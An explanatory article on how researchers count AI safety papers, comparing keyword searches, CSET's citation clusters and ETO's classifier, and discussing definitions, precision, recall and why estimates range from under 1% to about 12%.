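# Bibliometric counts of AI safety and alignment papers

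## What it takes to count AI safety papers

AI safety is, broadly, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from behaving in unintended or harmful ways. Estimates of its share of research papers differ more than tenfold. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put safety at less than 1% of AI research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's public data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), put it at about 2%. A project that used a language model to classify every accepted abstract at two machine-learning conferences in 2026 found 8.3%. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found about 12% through a keyword search of 2025 conference proceedings.

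Looser definitions of safety explain at most part of why some figures are higher. ETO calls its definition "very broad" and still got 2%, while the 8.3% comes from a narrower one. The groups also searched different sources and covered different years.

### Where the papers are

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including how many appear, who writes them and which ones cite which. It relies mostly on metadata (title, abstract, authors, date and reference list) because there are too many papers to read in full. For AI research, the metadata comes from arXiv, conference proceedings and citation databases.

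arXiv, pronounced "archive", is a free online repository that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. Moderators check that a submission is a scientific paper and on topic, but they do not review it as a journal's referees would. A paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it, is a preprint. Authors now submit about 32,000 papers a month to arXiv across all its fields, and they can replace a paper with a newer version at any time. The rules of entry change too. In November 2025 arXiv stopped taking computer-science review articles and position papers unless a peer-reviewed journal or conference had already accepted them, so a yearly count that runs across that date is not measuring quite the same thing on both sides of it.

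In machine learning, unlike most sciences, the prestigious outlets are annual conferences, not journals. The main three are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Researchers submit full papers, reviewers accept between a fifth and a third, and the organisers publish those as the proceedings. The proceedings leave out workshop papers, rejected papers, company reports and blog posts, and a good deal of safety work takes those forms.

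A citation database records each publication and the works it cites, so analysts can trace links between papers. CSET merged several such databases, including Web of Science, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph, with arXiv and other sources. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* puts the merged collection at 260 million articles.

### Five choices behind any count

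Anyone who counts safety papers has to choose a corpus (the set of papers to search), a definition of safety, a method of flagging papers, a rule for versions and dates, and whether to report a number or a share.

The choice of corpus alone can greatly change the share of papers that count as safety research. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from 2025, drawn from the big three machine-learning conferences and the main computational linguistics conferences. Roughly half of those papers dealt with generative AI. Toner and Acharya measured their safety papers as a share of 1.9 million papers from across AI research, much of which is applied work. For instance, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that about a tenth of English-language AI research has a medical application. Much of that medical work is published in medical journals and not at machine-learning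 conferences, so it enlarges Toner and Acharya's denominator but not Chalkidis and Søgaard's.

Even counting all AI papers requires judgement. Counting only the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category would miss most of the subject, because arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* lists vision, robotics, machine learning, multi-agent systems and language processing as separate categories. For their total, Toner and Acharya identified groups of papers in which more than half were about AI and counted every paper in those groups.

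A project can flag papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, or by looking for citation clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another heavily, whatever words they use. It can also train a classifier to decide from the title and abstract whether to flag each paper, or give that task to a general-purpose language model. Or people who know the field can choose papers one by one to produce a curated list.

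The way a count handles versions and dates affects both the total and the year in which growth seems to begin. The same work may appear as a preprint in May, a conference paper in December and a journal article the year after, so a database may contain duplicate records of it. Whoever does the counting has to decide which record to keep and which date to use. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the dashboard behind the 2% figure, specifies the date of publication. Using the date of the first preprint would put some of the same papers a year earlier.

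### Narrow and broad definitions

Narrow definitions limit AI safety to work on misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, or on systems capable enough to do enormous damage. Broad definitions cover most work on making AI dependable, including robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability (whether people can tell why it gave a particular output) and bias.

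The total in a count of AI safety papers depends heavily on whether it includes work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a system fail. In an early case, researchers changed photographs imperceptibly, and an image classifier then labelled a school bus an ostrich. Such work is central to safety research under a broad definition, but a reader worried about losing control of superhuman systems might classify it as computer vision. Of the 15,197 papers in Toner and Acharya's count, 4,406 are in a single cluster that is almost entirely about adversarial examples.

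According to Semafor, the term "AI safety" has also widened recently, from existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, to include issues such as bias. Some people in the field criticised the change and others welcomed it. Georgetown's 2% figure is based on the wider meaning.

Definitions of AI safety do not nest neatly from narrow to broad, so no fixed factor converts a broad count into a narrow one. Toner and Acharya include only technical research and leave out legal, political and social work, even when it bears closely on catastrophic risk. Chalkidis and Søgaard sort safety by kind of harm, from hate speech to help with chemical weapons. ETO includes fairness and user training but excludes research agendas. It would also exclude an article on how large-scale AI deployment might destabilise governments, which someone interested only in catastrophic risk could well want to count.

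Someone who wants to count papers on experiments in high-energy physics can start from the arXiv category of that name. AI safety has no equivalent. ETO found no authoritative journal, no single safety category in the leading repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in the field. arXiv's computer-science categories mostly follow techniques and kinds of data, whereas safety is a purpose that people pursue with every technique. In Toner and Acharya's data, for example, work on reward learning, in which a system infers from people what it should aim for, appeared among papers on human-robot interaction. Much of that work was intended to make robots respond better to individual users, not to improve safety. Whether such papers count depends on whether safety research is defined by its authors' intentions or by what its methods could be used for.

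### Precision, recall and the number of relevant papers

Any method will flag some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones. The usual standard for measuring these errors is human judgment. A paper is relevant if a careful reader, applying the project's stated definition, would accept it as AI safety. Precision is the share of flagged papers that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant papers that the method flags.

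Write F for the number of flagged papers and T for the number of relevant papers in the corpus. Some papers are both flagged and relevant, and there are two ways to count them. Starting from the flagged papers gives F × precision. Starting from the relevant ones gives T × recall. Both products count the same papers, so

F × precision = T × recall

and dividing by recall gives

T = F × precision / recall.

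In a hypothetical example, a keyword search of 10,000 papers flags 600. Readers check the flagged papers and find that 480 are relevant, a precision of 0.8. If recall is 0.6, those 480 are 60% of all the relevant papers, so the total number of relevant papers, T, is 480 / 0.6 = 800. The project would report that 6% of the 10,000 papers are relevant, when the real share is 8%.

Now let the same search run on the next year's 10,000 papers, after a change in fashion. More authors use the search terms, for safety work and for other things, so the search flags 900 papers, with precision down to 0.6 and recall up to 0.9. Then T is 900 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 600. Flagged papers have risen by half while relevant papers have fallen by a quarter. In general, with subscripts for the two years,

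F₂ / F₁ = (T₂ / T₁) × (recall₂ / recall₁) × (precision₁ / precision₂).

Even a method that is bad at finding safety papers gives the correct growth rate if its precision and recall stay constant. If they drift, part of the measured growth is an artefact. For dating the field, this drift matters more than the absolute error.

When precision and recall are equal, F equals T, so a total can be exactly right even if half the papers on the list don't belong there. The identity corrects errors only against one definition, so it cannot turn a count of fairness papers into a count of papers about misaligned systems.

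Precision is easier to estimate than recall because it only requires reading a random sample of the flagged papers. Estimating recall also requires knowing how many papers the method missed, and those are scattered among all the papers it did not flag. In the first invented year, 320 of the 9,400 unflagged papers are misses, or 3.4%, so a reader who samples 100 of them should expect to find three or four. Finding only one, or as many as six, would not be unusual, but one would imply a recall of 0.84 and six a recall of 0.46, so the estimate of T could be anywhere from about 570 to about 1,040. A rarer topic requires an even larger sample. Chalkidis and Søgaard write that their search of conference proceedings returned too many papers to validate manually, so they switched to more specific search terms. That probably improves precision and lowers recall, but by unknown amounts.

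### Number against share

The safety share is the number of flagged papers divided by all papers, or all AI papers, in the corpus for the same period. A rising share means that AI research is turning towards safety. During a boom in AI, the number of safety papers can easily rise without the share rising.

ETO found that yearly output of AI safety papers grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, yet safety was still only about 2% of AI research. Growth in AI research as a whole can explain only part of this. For 2017 to 2022, ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives growth of 315% for safety, compared with 121% for computer vision, 104% for language processing and 54% for robotics. Unless the rest of AI research grew extremely fast, safety's share must have risen over those years.

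The 2% doesn't show this because it is an average over the whole window, which describes the period fairly but is a poor guide to where the field stood at the end of it. The published totals confirm that the figure is an average. Computer vision, with about 400,000 articles, made up 32% of AI research, which implies about 1.25 million AI articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles for the same six years, or 2.4% of that total. ETO has since updated its data to cover 2019 to 2024, but its announcement gives no new share for safety, so the 2% rests on papers up to 2023.

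### What people want the counts for

People who count AI safety papers mostly want to know when the field grew. Advocates and journalists also use safety's share of AI papers to argue that it is neglected, and funders want to see which topics are crowded. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data essay whose timeline runs to June 2026, compares arXiv counts for 23 research directions with grants and a hand-collected table of 323 events to see whether money or research attention moved first. The essay warns that the height of its event charts reflects how thoroughly the author collected events, and that the collection was far more thorough for recent years. Paper counts can have a milder form of this problem, because years that the databases cover better will look busier.

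A paper count measures published output. ETO points out that military and commercial research may never be published, or even written up, and nobody knows how much of it there is. ETO's figures also exclude articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract. Nor does a count measure effort, because a paper adds one to the total whether it took a student three months or a team two years.

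The total also doesn't measure the papers' quality or how much safer any AI system became. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. If so, some of the growth in their robustness clusters displaced work that the field needed more.

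## Keyword searches of arXiv, citation databases and proceedings

A keyword search is the simplest way to identify safety papers. A researcher lists terms that safety papers tend to use, and a database returns every paper that contains them. For 2022, one such search returned 45 papers from an index that covers all of science, and another returned about 600 from a handful of conferences. Most of that gap comes from the choice of search terms.

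### From search string to yearly count

A search string is a set of terms joined by AND, OR and NOT. Quotation marks around "AI safety" restrict the search to that exact phrase, so it skips a paper that has "AI" in one sentence and "safety" in another. An asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any ending, so `align*` finds "aligned" and "alignment" but not "misaligned". The University of Arkansas' *Database Help* lists the same conventions for arXiv's search page. Some researchers instead download the records and write a program that looks for a sequence of letters anywhere in the text. This method finds "misaligned", but it also produces false matches, such as "hate" in "whatever".

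Searches usually cover each record's title, abstract and author keywords. Searching the full text improves recall but lowers precision, because many papers mention safety only once, in the introduction. Searching every field in a citation database can also return papers that merely cite a work with "AI safety" in its title.

People often limit arXiv searches to certain categories. Authors give each arXiv paper one primary category and can cross-list it in others. Suppose a paper about robots that learn from human corrections has robotics as its primary category and is cross-listed in machine learning and artificial intelligence. Adding up separate searches of the three categories would count it three times, while keeping only papers whose primary category is artificial intelligence would leave it out. Searching all the relevant categories together and counting each arXiv identifier once avoids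 both problems.

After the search, researchers remove duplicates, sometimes read the results to discard irrelevant papers, and sort the rest by year.

### Why "AI safety" finds too little and "safety" too much

For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (2025), Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan searched Scopus, a commercial index of journals, proceedings and books, for `"AI safety" OR "safe AI"` in titles, abstracts and keywords. They ran the search in June 2025 with no limit on years and ended up with 608 records, the oldest from 1995. They report removing duplicates and unrelated documents but don't give the number of records before cleaning.

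For 2017 to 2022, their yearly figures add up to 190 papers. ETO's estimate for the same six years is about 30,000, more than 150 times as many. ETO's broad definition can't account for all of that difference. Keyword searches also miss papers because researchers mostly name the technique they are working on, not the field it belongs to. A well-known example is *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell ask how to work out an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) include it among eleven papers they consider highly influential in AI safety, but its title and abstract contain neither "AI safety" nor "safe AI".

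Even this narrow phrase matches some odd papers. The 20 most-cited records in the Scopus study include a review of battery management for aircraft propulsion and a paper on an explainable AI framework whose acronym is SAFE-AI. The 608 records also include an erratum and 15 "conference reviews", which are Scopus entries for whole volumes of proceedings.

Single-word searches have the opposite problem of returning unrelated papers. "Safety" in a machine-learning abstract may refer to road, drug or food safety. Biologists use "alignment" for matching up DNA sequences, and translation researchers use it for matching words between two languages. Statisticians have long used "robust" to describe methods that a few outliers don't distort.

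Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used such words anyway and then read the results. Their string had three parts, and a paper had to match all of them:

- a term for AI, such as "artificial intelligence", "AGI" or "reinforcement learning"
- `safe*`, `robust*` or `align*`
- a word connected with some stage in a system's life, such as "design", `train*`, `operat*` or `delet*`

They ran the search on titles, abstracts and author keywords in Scopus and Web of Science up to 1 November 2023. After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by snowballing, which here meant following citations outwards from the eleven influential papers.

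Then they screened all the papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text. They excluded any that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or had results that applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 of 2,783, or about 14%. They don't say how many of the 383 came from snowballing, but it can't be more than 117, so the search string's precision was between 10% and 14%.

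The string as printed seems too broad to have returned only 2,666 papers. That is about 0.2% of the 1.25 million AI articles that ETO's figures imply for 2017 to 2022 alone, and "robust" is a common word in AI abstracts. The third condition can't have cut the number much, because it also accepts `model*`, `data*` and "system", which appear in almost every abstract in the field. The search probably had a further limit that the methods section doesn't mention, so anyone repeating it as printed would likely get a much longer list.

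The choice of `robust*` also affects what the study can show, because the term was bound to find many papers on noise and outliers in data. Those papers form the largest group that Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar kept. The smallest group deals with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that tamper with their own reward signal. Kasirzadeh explains in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that the review was meant to test the idea that AI safety is about preventing extinction, and she and Gyevnar concluded that the field is much wider. The requirement that papers state a safety motive only partly answers the objection about `robust*`, because it could only remove papers that the search had already found.

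### Searching topic by topic

Another approach is to break the field into topics and search for each. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, ran thirteen queries covering 1985 to 2019 in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, a free search engine that also includes preprints. One of these queries, `"AI safety" OR "safe AI"`, was the only one used in the later Scopus study.

The other queries varied a good deal in strictness. For adversarial robustness, a paper only had to contain the phrase "adversarial examples". For value alignment, it had to contain "value alignment" or "alignment problem", as well as both "artificial" and "ethics". The extra words exclude management papers about the values of companies and their staff, but they also exclude any technical paper that never uses the word "ethics". A paper on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it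 off) had to mention both "AI" and "risk".

Juric and colleagues left out some topics, including verifiability, because they couldn't find a query that returned mostly relevant papers. This biases any topic-by-topic count towards subjects with distinctive names. "Reward hacking" is easy to search for, but work on checking that a system meets its specification uses the same vocabulary as the rest of computer science.

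For their count of generative-AI risks, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of conference papers from 2022 to 2025. Their basic safety terms were "safe", "harm", "threat", "risk", "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), "adversarial attack" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions). They added the terms for every kind of harm they were tracking, such as "toxic", "fairness", "violence", "cyber", "misinformation" and "addiction". They found about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9% of all papers) and over 2,000 in 2025 (about 12%).

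The list they printed differs slightly from the one they used on the proceedings, where they switched to some narrower terms. They give only examples of these, such as "child abuse" in place of "child". The printed list can't have produced a figure as low as 12%, because it includes "representation" as a fairness term. That word is so common in machine learning that the R in ICLR stands for it. They left out "bias" because it is also a common technical word.

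Another result suggests that they narrowed the fairness terms a lot. When they searched papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, only about 15% counted as AI safety. That figure should have been far higher if the plain word "fairness" had still been on the list of search terms.

### How much the choice of topics matters

The four searches use very different definitions of the field. The table shows how each search string handles four of the most disputed topics.

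| Study | Explainability and interpretability | Adversarial attacks | Fairness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Two queries | "Adversarial examples" | Only with "ethics" | Only with "artificial" and "ethics" |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | No term | No term, but `robust*` finds many | No term | `align*` |
| Azmi and colleagues | No term | No term | No term | No term |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | No term | "Adversarial attack", "jailbreak" | "Fairness" and related terms | No term |

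A search can still find a paper whose topic has no term on its list if the paper uses another listed word. For instance, two of the four searches would find an interpretability paper that calls its method "safe". But a paper on training a language model to follow people's preferences could easily use "alignment" throughout and never mention harm, risk or safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard's search would miss that paper, although many readers would consider it central to the field.

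In the 2020 study, interpretability contributed more growth than any other topic. Without the two interpretability queries, the field would have looked smaller and its growth slower. In the 2025 proceedings, the two largest areas were false or misleading information and discrimination, and substantially fewer papers covered malicious use. Much of the 12% therefore comes from work on whether chatbots get their facts right, and the search has no term for misalignment.

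### Did anyone check the results?

Only Juric and colleagues report a precision figure for a search. They adjusted their queries until 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, but they don't give the sample size. If they sampled 20 papers and 18 were relevant, the true precision could easily be as low as 70%. Repeated adjustment also tends to inflate the final figure, unless the last check uses a fresh sample. They tuned the queries on Scopus before using them in the other two databases, and they warn that the quality of Google Scholar's results varies substantially.

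Some of the papers Juric and colleagues counted may not be about AI safety. Their table of the most common keywords includes forecasting (1,289 occurrences), decision trees (1,017) and fuzzy systems (929), and the journal with the most technical safety papers is *Expert Systems with Applications*. They treat these methods as tools of AI safety research, and correctly point out that decision trees are easier to understand than neural networks. A more likely explanation for these keywords is that the interpretability query matched a great many applied papers that described their models as interpretable. Such papers are correct results for "interpretability", but it is much less clear that a decision tree for forecasting sales counts as AI safety research.

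Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read every paper they kept, which is a stronger check than reading a sample. They acknowledge that their labelling involved some personal bias, but don't report how often two readers agreed on which papers to keep. Azmi and colleagues report no precision check.

Chalkidis and Søgaard checked their results for company documents by looking at each keyword in context. They didn't do the same for the conference papers, and argue that this is acceptable because they care about the general trend and not the exact numbers. But they didn't test whether precision and recall held steady from year to year. A random sample of 200 flagged papers from 2025 would have given the precision to within about six percentage points, and a second sample from 2022 would have revealed any large change in precision. Checking both samples would have taken two days at two minutes per abstract.

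### When the growth began

Juric and colleagues found a marked rise in AI safety papers from 2015. Papers on AI ethics had been increasing since 2003, and faster since 2010, whereas AI policy had almost no literature until 2018. These findings are dated, since the data stop in 2019, before ChatGPT, and the 2020 paper describes reward hacking and safe exploration as just emerging. Juric and colleagues also warn that the number of places to publish had grown, which would raise the count even if researchers' interests had stayed the same.

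Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh date the growth from 2016 and attribute it partly to the spread of deep learning. The two studies' dates are close even though their search strings were quite different, so a rise in the mid-2010s is probably real. The studies aren't fully independent, though, because both drew on Scopus and Web of Science.

Azmi and colleagues date the start of rapid growth to 2020 because 82% of their records come from the last five years. That is weak evidence, since most papers in any fast-growing series are recent. Their yearly figures suggest a later start. They found 38 papers from 2020, 47 from 2021, 45 from 2022, 86 from 2023 and 198 from 2024. The jump came after the release of ChatGPT, and some of it may be due to authors starting to use the phrase "AI safety" for work they would have done anyway.

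Of the four studies, only Chalkidis and Søgaard's reports what share of papers were about safety. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, but their share rose by only a third because the conferences also published nearly three times as many papers overall.

### What keywords are good for, and what it costs to fix them

The main advantage of a keyword search is that other people can see how it was done. Anyone with access to Scopus can rerun Azmi and colleagues' search in a few minutes, and try another if they disagree with it. The results should be close but not identical, because databases add old papers as well as new ones. A keyword search can also find new papers that nobody has cited yet, and it takes little enough work that two people can search 18,000 papers.

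Those advantages depend on publishing the exact search string and every filter, which two of the four studies apparently didn't do. The choice of search terms also implicitly defines the field, since adding `robust*` or "fairness" changes which papers count as AI safety research. Readers may not notice this because the result is a single number.

Researchers usually correct for this by screening the results by hand. If they apply the same standard to every year, screening removes the errors caused by changing precision. But screening is slow. Reading 2,783 titles and abstracts at two minutes each takes about 93 hours, before anyone opens a full paper, and in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's case six in seven papers were irrelevant. Screening also makes the count harder to repeat, because two people may disagree about whether a paper has a clear safety motive.

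Screening can't recover papers that the search never found. To fill that gap, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, went through the publications of individual researchers and 35 labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research. By July 2025 they had collected 1,397 papers beyond the original 383. Some appeared after the first search ended, so the ratio doesn't measure that search's recall, but it suggests how much safety research a search of mainly peer-reviewed work misses. They still excluded blog posts, which rarely have usable metadata, and they note that choosing organisations by hand may introduce its own bias. The collection includes papers from unlisted labs only if the original search had found them.

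A less laborious option is to use a deliberately loose keyword search as a first filter, then sort the results with citation links or a language model.

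## Citation clusters in CSET's Map of Science

For their February 2022 study, Toner and Acharya used keywords only to find promising groups of papers. They then counted every paper in those groups, including papers with none of the keywords. The groups came from CSET's Map of Science, an interactive chart that groups most of the world's research literature by citation links. Toner and Acharya chose their groups before August 2021, so their totals describe the field before ChatGPT.

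### How citations sort papers into clusters

Researchers mostly cite earlier work on the same problem, so papers on one subject form a dense cluster of citation links, with relatively few links to the rest of science. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes how CSET located these clusters. CSET began with about 55 million papers that each had at least one reference and at least one citation, joined by 1.4 billion citation links.

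The Leiden algorithm then divided the papers into groups with high modularity, which is the share of links that stay inside a group minus the share expected to by chance. Suppose there are two groups with equal numbers of links. Random links would stay inside a group half the time, so if 90% of the real links do, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

Rahkovsky and colleagues adjusted the algorithm until the average cluster had a few hundred papers. They broke up clusters with fewer than 50 papers, because these changed too much between runs. Then they put each leftover paper, and each of about 50 million others with weaker connections, into the cluster it had the most links to. This produced 126,915 clusters containing 104.9 million papers. A new paper that nobody has cited can still join a cluster through its own references.

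Toner and Acharya's count includes two papers that a keyword search would have missed. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014), one of the two most-cited robustness papers in the count, is the source of the school bus image that a classifier labelled an ostrich. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), the most-cited interpretability paper, introduced a way to see what the inner layers of an image classifier respond to. Neither has any of the study's keywords for its area in its title or abstract, but the cluster method includes both because so many later papers on the same subjects cite them.

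Papers also cite each other for reasons other than a shared topic, such as a shared method or language. One cluster that Toner and Acharya examined contained some interpretability papers along with work on negotiation and English classes. Each paper also goes into only one cluster, even if it covers two subjects. Toner and Acharya warn that some work on reward learning may be in clusters about reinforcement learning in general, which they didn't count.

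A test by Rahkovsky and colleagues suggests that this kind of scattering is common. Review articles usually survey a single topic, but on average only 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. Reviews also cite background material, so this figure exaggerates the scattering, but what experts consider one topic may well be spread over several clusters.

### From 42 clusters to eight

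Toner and Acharya took their three areas of safety research, and the vocabulary for each, from three overviews of the field. These were an essay by researchers at Google's AI lab DeepMind, a list of research topics from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and a 2018 literature review. Their keywords were:

- for robustness, "adversarial example", "adversarial learning", "safe exploration", "machine learning security", "error correction", "safety margin", "graceful degradation" and three spellings of "failsafe"
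- for interpretability, "transparency", `explainab*` and `interpretab*`
- for reward learning, "human feedback", "imitation learning", "inverse reinforcement learning", "reward learning", "value learning", "scalable supervision", "specification gaming", "wireheading" and "corrigibility"
- for safety in general, "AI alignment", "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence"

They left out "distributional shift", which means data that differs from a system's training data, because authors use the phrase in many areas of machine learning.

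A cluster made the first list if at least 5% of its papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were about AI. Forty-two clusters qualified. The 5% threshold was deliberately low, but the 50% threshold mostly limited the list to computer science. According to CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science*, 95% of clusters in which 50% to 75% of papers are about AI belong to that field, as do nearly all clusters above 75%. A cluster of medical or philosophical papers about AI safety was therefore unlikely to qualify.

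Next, Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 recent titles from each of the 42 clusters: the ten most-cited papers, the ten with the most links to the rest of the cluster, and up to ten reviews. They then eliminated 29 clusters, on subjects such as visual navigation, electronic health records and spelling correction. The spelling correction cluster was probably among the 42 because of the keyword "error correction". The titles weren't a random sample, so a cluster could be eliminated because its safety papers were not prominent. Toner and Acharya don't estimate how many relevant papers they lost at this stage.

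They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each of the remaining 13 clusters. Each sample was large enough to estimate the cluster's share of relevant papers to within about ten percentage points, which takes at most about 96 papers. They dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the sample was relevant.

All five clusters that failed were candidates for interpretability. One was mainly about human-robot interaction, including how to make a robot's movements easier for people to predict. Another was about "disentanglement", which means training models whose internal variables correspond to separate features of the world. That makes a model easier to interpret, but researchers often pursue it for other reasons. Toner and Acharya estimated that about 530 of the 2,775 papers in the five clusters were relevant. The exact cutoff hardly mattered, because at most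 28% of the papers in any rejected cluster were relevant, compared with well over 50% in every accepted one.

### How many of the 15,197 papers were relevant?

The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevance gives the number of relevant papers.

| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated relevance | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
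| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% | 793 |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% | 617 |
| Interpretability | Ways to interpret models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% | 3,028 |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 1,172 |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% | 1,531 |
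| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback | 1,352 | 81% | 1,095 |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% | 270 |
| Total | | 15,197 | 84% | about 12,700 |

In their appendix, Toner and Acharya give 56% instead of 81% and 59% instead of 62% for the last two clusters. Using those figures lowers the total to about 12,400. The 3-point gap is trivial, but the 25-point gap is too large to be rounding. It may come from two rounds of reading with different rules. The reward-learning clusters contain many papers on learning from demonstrations, in which a robot copies what a person does, and Toner and Acharya call accepting such work borderline.

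Sampling error alone could move the total by about 650 papers in either direction, but the definition of relevance matters more. Toner and Acharya checked whether each sampled paper belonged to the area in question, such as robustness, not whether its authors were trying to make AI safer. Leaving out reward learning, much of which had other aims, would lower the total to about 9,800.

The adversarial-examples cluster alone supplies 29% of the flagged papers and a third of the relevant ones.

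The total excludes a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk. Its most-cited works included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned broad worries about AI into specific technical problems. Toner and Acharya estimated that 41% of the cluster's papers were relevant, just enough to pass their last test, but it failed an earlier one because fewer than half its papers were about AI. The rest included futurism, philosophy of intelligence and studies of public opinion. The cluster's most-cited work was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book that many AI researchers regard with scepticism.

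Including the cluster would add only about 520 relevant papers, or 4%. But readers who define safety narrowly may care more about those 520 than about the 4,230 on adversarial examples.

### Less than 1% of what?

Toner and Acharya's denominator was the 1.9 million papers in the nearly 2,000 clusters that were mostly about AI. The 15,197 papers equal 0.8% of that number, and the 12,700 relevant papers equal about 0.7%. They concluded that safety research "may make up less than 1 percent" of AI research.

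The method's recall is unknown. About 1.88 million papers were in AI clusters that Toner and Acharya didn't count. If 1% of those were relevant, the method missed 18,800 papers, more than it found in all eight clusters. Recall would then be 40%, and the true share would be about 1.7%. This is quite possible, since a cluster of 1,000 papers with 40 on explainability would have fallen below the 5% keyword threshold. ETO's later classifier, which classifies papers individually under a broader definition, gives about 2%.

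The denominator is also debatable. Rahkovsky and colleagues counted only AI clusters that had produced at least 20 papers in the previous year, and found 600 clusters containing 1,032,850 papers. If these included all eight safety clusters, which seems likely but isn't certain, the same 15,197 papers would make up about 1.5% of AI research. The claim that safety makes up "less than 1 percent" of AI research therefore depends partly on including clusters that were small or no longer active.

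Toner and Acharya ask readers to treat the study as "an initial, exploratory look". They chose three areas that don't cover all of AI safety, relied on their own judgment about what was relevant, and expected many relevant papers to be in other clusters. As an informal check, they repeated some searches with Chinese translations of the keywords and found no further clusters. That makes it less likely that they missed a large body of Chinese safety research, but it doesn't rule out relevant papers scattered thinly through other clusters.

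A follow-up CSET study, *Who Cares About Trust?*, supports the concern about scattered papers. Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco looked for clusters with many papers on trustworthy AI. They found that "interpretability", "explainability" and "privacy" were concentrated in relatively few clusters, while "safety", "robustness" and "reliability" were spread widely across AI research, so counting whole clusters works much better for the first three topics than for the last three.

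Toney and Probasco required at least 25% of a cluster's papers to match their keywords, five times Toner and Acharya's threshold. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports that their 18 clusters still contained 29,858 papers from just five years. Their keywords came from a framework by the US standards agency NIST and covered a wider range of subjects, including privacy and security. ETO notes that its classifier had found a similar number of safety papers, about 30,000. This similarity is weak support for either figure, because the definitions differ and the 29,858 includes every paper in the 18 clusters, relevant or not.

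### How fast each area grew

The robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014. Output rose slowly from about 2015 and much faster from around 2017, growing rapidly in both the United States and China between 2018 and 2020. Interpretability research also grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. The United States published the most interpretability papers, with the European Union close behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that Europe's 2016 privacy law encouraged this work, because it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

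Reward learning grew less sharply because papers on it were already appearing regularly in the early 2010s. Its three most-cited works date from 2000, 2004 and 2009. Toner and Acharya think the difference may be due to interest in robotics, which stayed fairly steady while deep learning boomed. The separate AI-risk cluster grew steadily from 2010.

These dates agree fairly well with the keyword searches by Juric and colleagues, who found a marked rise in safety papers from 2015. But the robustness curve may exaggerate how suddenly the work began. The largest robustness cluster formed around papers that cite a discovery first published in 2013 and 2014, so it was bound to be almost empty before then. Computer-security researchers had already spent about a decade studying how spammers evade filters, and much of that work is probably in other clusters.

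The selection method also favoured growth. Toner and Acharya judged clusters by titles from the previous five years, so a cluster whose safety work had stopped by 2015 would probably have been rejected. They estimated relevance for each cluster as a whole, not year by year, so it is impossible to tell whether the share of relevant papers changed as the clusters grew. They plotted the number of papers, not their share of AI research. In a May 2022 summary of the study, Acharya asked how meaningful the growth was.

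### The clusters no longer exist

CSET rebuilt the Map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their clusters but six months before they published. It added more data, switched to a more stable clustering method and renumbered every cluster. The original eight clusters no longer existed in their old form, so Toner and Acharya listed the most similar new cluster for each, which they described as "fairly similar".

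Clusters can also change without any new data, because the Leiden algorithm involves some randomness. Rahkovsky and colleagues tested this by making nine maps for each of three periods, changing only the random starting point, and using each map to forecast which clusters would grow fastest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts scored between 0.16 and 0.19 for science as a whole but between 0.08 and 0.43 for AI clusters, mainly because the makeup of the AI clusters changed from map to map. Toner and Acharya worked from a single map and don't report whether another run would have given a similar total.

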